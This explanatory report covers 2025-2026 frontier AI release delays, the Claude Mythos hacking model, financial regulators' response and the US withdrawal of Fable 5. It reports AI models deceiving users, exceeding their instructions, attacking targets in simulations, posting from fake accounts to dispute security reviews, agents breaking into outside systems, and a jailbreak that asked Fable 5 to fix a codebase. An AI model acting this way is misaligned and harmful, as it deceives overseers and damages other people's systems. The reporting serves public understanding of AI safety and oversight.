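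OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 also left GPT-6 Astra on the market. The same day, UK AISI published results from simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In the simulations, Astra also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning because the model was uncertain and attacked even targets it had described as real.

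OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for going beyond its instructions but kept selling its predecessor, which a government tester had caught doing the same. This is defensible, because OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6.1 to be worse, and withholding a new model disrupts customers much less than withdrawing one they already use. But OpenAI in effect compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, and that comparison cannot show whether the predecessor was safe enough.

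### Praise for the decision, and doubts about who made it

Several British academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout, in comments the Science Media Centre collected for journalists (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Baronchelli thought it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Barez called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release after poor safety tests.

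Barez nevertheless wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Barez said outside evaluators would not be enough if companies could steer them, and warned against letting developers capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, went further and called for enforceable rules written by governments. Newman-Griffis said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

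Baronchelli also warned that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. The tendency to ignore limits that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 could therefore grow when many copies of a model work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A company that tests one agent at a time could then underestimate this fault. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks remain, and to continue the research needed to understand them.

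Jackson made the fullest case against leaving the choice to OpenAI. Jackson wrote that the company deserved credit but had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had been slow to tell officials about an incident in Australia. It also had a strong financial interest in selling the best model. Some users responded to the announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Even if OpenAI kept making good decisions, Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and companies further behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, had a strong incentive to hurry. Jackson concluded that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

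GPT-6.1 is an awkward example for critics of the voluntary system, because OpenAI held the model back without a regulator having to block its release. The critics worry that next time a company may see equally bad results and release the model anyway. The public would probably not know, since it learned of GPT-6.1's results only because OpenAI chose to disclose them. Requiring companies to report such results would help with this, even if governments had no power over releases.

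Jackson anticipated the cynics' explanation, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were. The timing makes this somewhat plausible. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and a week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. But Jackson thought that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Announcing that a model deceives people more than the previous one would also be a strange way to advertise it. It is more plausible that OpenAI wanted to look responsible before the White House meeting, and this could be true even if the test results were as bad as Jain said.

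### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Two months later Anthropic announced that it too had delayed work at several stages, from training to release. Its chief executive gave the reasons on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing "to hold it back when something looks wrong". He still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thought that companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

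Anthropic's pause in releasing new models was the delay that followed most directly from a finding. The company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It did so because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, fell below the standard it thought more capable models needed. The pause pushed back some launches and is to last until the classifiers improve. In the quoted passage, Amodei does not name the models or say how long the pause will be.

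Anthropic also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Internal use raises more concern about a model taking unauthorised actions on the company's own systems than about malicious customers, so better filters against such customers would do little to reduce the risk. Amodei doesn't give dates for this case either.

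In the best-known delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the decision. Anthropic had decided that the new models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra time mainly to protect their weights better and improve their alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

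Press reports described these measures differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly reported the training delay, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) correctly reported the pause in general releases. Johnson, however, wrote that the company was holding back a release for six weeks, which seems to combine the two measures. Amodei said the six weeks applied to pretraining and gave no end date for the release pause. Johnson's readers could reasonably have expected the withheld models in mid-January, which Amodei had not promised.

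Anthropic will instead decide in January whether to start pretraining. Amodei wrote that the company could wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then. Delaying this early also postpones the dangers that a powerful model poses before release, such as theft. The disadvantage is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Anthropic therefore delayed as a precaution, relying on its judgement of its own defences and training methods rather than on a test result.

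Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presented this as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself. The delay leaves time for quick automated safety tests, but probably not for a full examination by expert red-teamers.

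Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on the purpose. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead. It was also under new pressure to grow after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, with trading starting on 19 November. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed to another sacrifice by Anthropic, which was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety.

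Critics asked whether six weeks could achieve much. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is far too short to allow such a delay. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project considered Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted Amodei's account of Anthropic's record, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases is forced to act by circumstances.

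Amodei and Lifland are judging the six-week delay by different goals. Six weeks may be enough to install better security, and waiting that long is a real sacrifice in a close race. It is very little time to work out how to align systems much more capable than people, but Amodei did not say it would be enough for that.

These delays were voluntary and came only three months after Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause. Anthropic's rules did not require this much caution, and they do not require it for the company's next model.

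### What the delays have in common

The table compares these cases. It lists Anthropic's pause in releases separately from its delay in pretraining, because they had different causes.

| Case | What was found | Who found it | How late | What changed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fluent text that people might misuse | OpenAI | Before release | OpenAI published small versions first | Almost nine months for the full model |
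| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophancy | Expert testers suspected a problem; users made it plain | Mostly after release | OpenAI restored the previous version | No delay; withdrawal began after three days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Frequent scheming and deception in an early version | Apollo Research | During development | Anthropic released a later, corrected version | None announced |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No finding announced; tests were incomplete | OpenAI | Days before the planned launch | OpenAI ran more tests | About three weeks |
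| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and more unauthorised actions | OpenAI | Shortly before the planned October release | OpenAI dropped this version | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic's release pause, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Anthropic | Before general release | Anthropic pushed back some launches | Until the classifiers improve |
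| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No finding announced; the company raised its standard | Anthropic | Before pretraining | Anthropic postponed pretraining | At least six weeks, with a decision in January |

In every case that led to a delay, the developer's own staff made the deciding judgement. Apollo, the only outside evaluator in the table, gave the bluntest advice, and Anthropic corrected the model in response but did not announce a delay. One case is not enough to show that companies discount outside advice. Developers also have more chances to act on their own results, because they see them first and can test every version of a model.

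The companies also stood to lose few customers by waiting. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days before it gave up GPT-6.1, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it improved its filters. A company whose product had fallen behind its rivals' would lose more customers by waiting, and none of these cases shows whether it would still wait.

The cases also differ in whether the company could undo the release. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o within days. It could not have recalled an open-weight model, and it delayed releasing one even though it had announced no bad result. It is sensible to demand more evidence before a launch that can't be reversed, but this test works less well for a model like GPT-6.1, whose unauthorised actions could do lasting damage before the company switched it off.

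OpenAI also had firmer evidence against GPT-6.1 than against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's testers had only an impression that something was wrong, and OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good scores. By September 2026 it had alignment tests on which GPT-6.1 did visibly worse than its predecessor. These results probably made it easier to say no to a launch, as did OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let bad behaviour block one. However, OpenAI was also under much greater pressure by then, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. A year earlier, it might have released a model with the same scores.

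All of these comparisons rest on delays that the companies chose to reveal, often well after the decision. Anthropic's pause in releases had already begun when Amodei described it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, while defending the company's record, he had mentioned that it held back its Mythos model for four months. Companies may have delayed other models without saying so. Some models may also have done as badly as GPT-6.1 in private tests and gone on sale on schedule. These would be much harder to discover, because their developers would have little reason to publish the results.

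## Claude Mythos Preview and the response of financial authorities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company would offer it only to selected organisations. The same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about it. Over the following months, supervisors in North America and Europe urged banks to fix their software faster, and some supervisors postponed routine checks to give banks time. Bank supervisors had no power over Anthropic's release decisions, so they concentrated on the banks that an attacker might target.

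### What Anthropic reported

To break into a system through its software, an attacker must find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the program, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model could do both.

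Their clearest comparison used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had already fixed them in a newer version. Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for the old version twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

They also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, all fully up to date.

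The researchers also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days, flaws that nobody had yet reported, so that it could not repeat answers from its training data. They gave it a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, with a short prompt to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain serious flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

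Mythos Preview found one flaw this way in FFmpeg, software that many video services use. When FFmpeg decodes a video frame, it records which "slice" of the frame each block belongs to, and uses 65,535 to mark blocks that belong to none. An attacker could build a frame with so many slices that one of them was numbered 65,535, which would make the program write data in the wrong place and crash. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so it is better evidence that the model can find flaws than that it can exploit them.

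Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This total was partly an estimate. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic assumed the rest would be about as accurate.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Once Anthropic releases a full report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the company already had the same report in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint how serious the flaw is.

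### Project Glasswing

The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training by Anthropic. The skill is useful for defence as well as attack. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they had from earlier automated testing tools, but attackers could benefit more in the short run if developers released such models carelessly.

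Anthropic therefore tried to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

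Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to sell models of similar ability eventually, but first needed filters that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these filters on a less dangerous model. Anthropic's current thresholds, which do not cover cyberattacks, would not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

### The bank meeting and what followed

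Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the meeting at short notice. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the Trump administration's legal dispute with Anthropic.

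The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so it was probably not a reaction to the published report. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) says the meeting undoubtedly reflected those talks. Officials seem to have acted on what Anthropic told them privately, before outsiders had time to examine the evidence.

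The government and Anthropic described the restricted release differently. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic was holding the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic said wider release would depend on better safeguards and did not mention waiting for officials.

The officials at the meeting raised no specific threat to banks. They urged the executives to run Mythos on their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), and within a week Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it. In mid-May, Dimon thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working full time on the problem. By then, some of the early panic at the big banks had eased, and they had a long list of repairs to make.

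Authorities elsewhere reacted almost as fast. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. The same month, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, named Mythos Preview in a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warned that banks' usual ways of fixing flaws and responding to attacks might not keep up. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that by 15 April supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were gathering information and preparing to ask banks how ready they were.

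In May Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They wanted firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. But the statement added no new requirements and mostly repeated existing advice.

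Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* on 20 May that the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. The pause gives banks more time to fix flaws, because preparing for an examination takes up staff who could be doing that work. Sources told Noonan and colleagues that examiners were still discussing cybersecurity with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight.

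Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised the administration's response in a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren complained that the administration had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model while continuing to loosen bank supervision. She also criticised staff cuts at the national cybersecurity agency and a proposed rule under which examiners could act on a weakness only if it was "likely" to cause material financial harm. She asked for answers to eight questions by 16 June, including what the Treasury had done to protect banks from zero-day attacks.

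Warren's objection to the rule is strong. The likelihood of an attack through a flaw that nobody has exploited yet is hard to estimate, so examiners might have to wait until it was too late. However, the regulators had proposed the rule in October 2025, six months before Mythos, so it was not a response to the model. The question was whether they should have reconsidered it after Mythos.

The ECB made the most specific demands. On 7 July its chief supervisor, Buch, told the chief executives of the eurozone's largest banks to submit action plans by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Each plan had to include concrete measures, people responsible for them, resources and deadlines. Buch also told banks to deal promptly with weaknesses supervisors had already found. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to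 February 2027. Canepa, reporting for Reuters, contrasted this with softer comments from the Fed and the Bank of England.

Some changes in supervision that year had causes other than Mythos. On 16 July American regulators announced stricter handling of banks' most sensitive documents, such as reading them at the bank instead of copying them to government systems. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) mentions cybersecurity but not AI. In April the regulators had clarified that their guidance on banks' statistical models does not apply to generative AI. Bowman (2026), the Fed's head of supervision, explained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose.

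By September the Fed was warning that AI could combine several flaws into a single fast attack, though it relied on other researchers' reports rather than its own tests. According to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026), US bank regulators had seen no material effect on the financial sector. The banks' repairs may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller or slower to arrive than officials feared.

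### Why financial regulators moved first

Financial regulators could act without a new law. Buch based the ECB's demands on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already sets rules for how EU banks manage technology risk. British regulators relied on their existing resilience rules. In the United States, examiners already inspected banks' cybersecurity, and regulators required banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks.

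The financial authorities also knew which companies to contact, because a handful of banks handle much of the financial system's business. Bessent and Powell could speak to the heads of several of them in one room. Software companies, hospitals and water utilities run vulnerable systems too, but there are far more of them, and no single supervisor could summon them all.

Regulators could see how a software flaw might become a financial crisis. Banks depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software and on many of the same outside suppliers. The BIS, an institution that serves central banks, warned in July that much more capable attackers could therefore do damage far beyond a single bank. For example, if attackers use a flaw in a shared cloud service to stop several banks from making payments, customers may also doubt banks that weren't attacked. The chair of the Financial Stability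 Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also stressed the importance of resilience at shared technology providers in a letter to the G20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

This made the response fast but narrow. A bank supervisor can make a bank install a patch sooner, but it generally cannot make the volunteers who maintain an open-source program write one.

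### How well the finding held up

The UK AI Security Institute soon published its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

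The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. Large banks are usually much better defended than the simulation. According to the trade body UK Finance, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee acknowledged this limitation but still judged that recent AI progress had increased the risk to financial stability.

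In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) identifies the stronger version as the one Glasswing partners had been using since 7 April. The institute's first results had therefore understated what those partners could do.

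Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, published on 11 June, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure skill at writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The size of that lead is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from the weaker early version of Mythos, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

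Skill at finding flaws is harder to measure, because the best models had nearly mastered every good test of it. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) instead counts the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

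These figures do not show how much Mythos contributed, because companies were also spending far more on the search. With the same money, older models might have found many of the same flaws. Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the two effects. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* notes that Mozilla made about 25 fixes a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it used Opus 4.6 with a better harness, and 423 in April, when Mythos accounted for 271 bugs. Both the better harness and the better model seem to have mattered.

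The strongest evidence against a leap came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data that other AI tools had already checked. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised several false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a "particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. However, there may have been little left to find in such a thoroughly checked program.

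The security firm AISLE reported that even small, open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, which reviews the sceptics' arguments, objects that AISLE had given the models hints. When another firm, Semgrep, tested frontier models without hints, the models failed to find the flaws. Recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

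Some users also found Mythos less impressive than the announcement suggested. The security company XBOW thought Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, using Mythos alongside two other models, found that about 30% of the reported flaws were not real, though the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching.

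Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was probably about as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. This could save a lot of work, because people have to check the reports. Anthropic later counted 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software but had disclosed only 1,596 of them, about 7%.

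Banks have to install the patches whether the extra flaws were found with Mythos or by spending more on older models. If cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, restricting Mythos protects banks less than Anthropic hoped, and banks need to install patches even faster.

### The charge that it was marketing

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to promote itself. The announcement did have commercial value. Anthropic told some of the world's largest companies that it had a uniquely powerful product, let them try it free, and listed a later price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Government warnings then brought the model more publicity.

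Anthropic replied with more evidence on exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* on 22 May that the ability to develop exploits had been one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They had been most worried that Mythos could combine the parts of an attack into a complete one. Independent evidence supports Anthropic on this point. UK AISI saw the model complete long attacks, and Epoch AI concluded that its abilities were not just hype.

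The charge is more convincing for the claims about finding flaws, because Anthropic presented thousands of discoveries as evidence of a leap in ability without showing how many an older model would have found with the same budget. But an announcement can be good marketing and still be accurate, and Anthropic gave up sales to most customers by restricting the model.

### Who got the model and who did not

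The restricted release put banks without Mythos at a disadvantage, because they had to wait for other people to find and fix flaws in their systems. Banks with access could search for such flaws themselves before attackers had a similar tool.

By late April, banks around the world were rushing to get access to Mythos, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly confirmed as having the model, though four other large American banks reportedly had it. Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. The US Treasury also asked Anthropic for the model, and the OCC was trying it out by May.

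Eurozone banks did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told them in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that they were still excluded in July, when the ECB asked for their plans. The ECB was therefore asking banks to prepare for a danger they could not test for with the model that had caused the alarm.

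Banks without access to Mythos could still protect themselves by installing patches for shared software, and much of what the ECB wanted, such as replacing outdated systems and limiting who can log in, did not require the model. But banks also run their own software, which Glasswing's partners had no reason to search for vulnerabilities.

Giving every bank access would have created a different risk, because each new user is another opportunity for theft or misuse, and the head start is less useful if attackers get the model too. Anthropic, a private American company, was making this trade-off for banks on several continents and had no duty to treat them equally. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, to which qualifying security professionals can apply.

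### Agreements to test models before release

Mythos also added to the pressure to give the US government earlier access to such models. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Its predecessor had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

The evidence that Mythos prompted the new agreements is circumstantial. The agreements came about a month after the bank meeting, while officials were still working out what the model could do. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* describes Washington as moving "very quickly" from a hands-off approach to hard questions. The debate shifted from whether AI needed any guardrails to whether the government should review the most powerful models before their release. Some people proposed requiring federal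 approval for each model, as is required for new drugs.

CAISI might have extended its earlier agreements to more companies even without Mythos. Mythos more plausibly explains why it did so in May and why three large developers were willing to sign. Without an agreement, officials would have depended on these developers to warn them if one of them built the next such model, as they had depended on Anthropic in April. In June the government went further, with an executive order on early access to new models and an order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for several weeks.

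## US government action on the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model, even when they told officials beforehand what it could do, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Then, within two weeks, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the White House had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. At the start of June, President Trump had ordered officials to write a voluntary procedure for such cases, but they had not finished it.

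### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", which are defined only by their hacking ability. A model that helps people make biological weapons or deceives its users would not qualify on those grounds. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials.

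The same agencies had to design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

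All of this is voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and doesn't remove officials' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest protections Anthropic had applied to any model, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement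 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Such requests are hard to restrict because programmers make them every day and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

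It is unclear how the report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny this at a House hearing, S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. He said the government based its decision on its evaluation of the risks, not "on a phone call."

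At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person. Lutnick cited a law covering civilian technology that rival militaries might use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models required the restrictions.

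The order also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's representatives held online meetings with officials, and its technical staff visited the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. According to 董 in *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”*, the company also said it had applied for a licence. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

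Accounts of how the controls ended differ slightly. Anthropic wrote that the government had lifted them on both models, whereas S&P Global described a partial reversal. The difference may be due to Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as "a fragile truce".

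### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor from the start, and its later tests support this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. An attacker could therefore already have gotten the same help from other models.

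In explaining the lapse, Anthropic said it sets its misuse classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak unlocks only harmless work. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique unlocked requests within this margin but not the model's dangerous abilities.

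Those tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not whether the same technique would also expose harder ones. Fable 5 can find much harder flaws when nothing blocks it, and if the technique worked on a well-defended program, a weaker model could not match the result. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not publish results from harder targets. An official who saw a new way past the safeguards three days after launch had some reason to worry about what else it would make possible.

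The government has given much less detail. Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Kessler, asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, said such work belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI.

Anthropic, which had a clear interest in a favourable verdict, wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its assessment does not obviously support withdrawing the model. However, CAISI may have tested them only after the order, or officials may have decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

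During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a different one.

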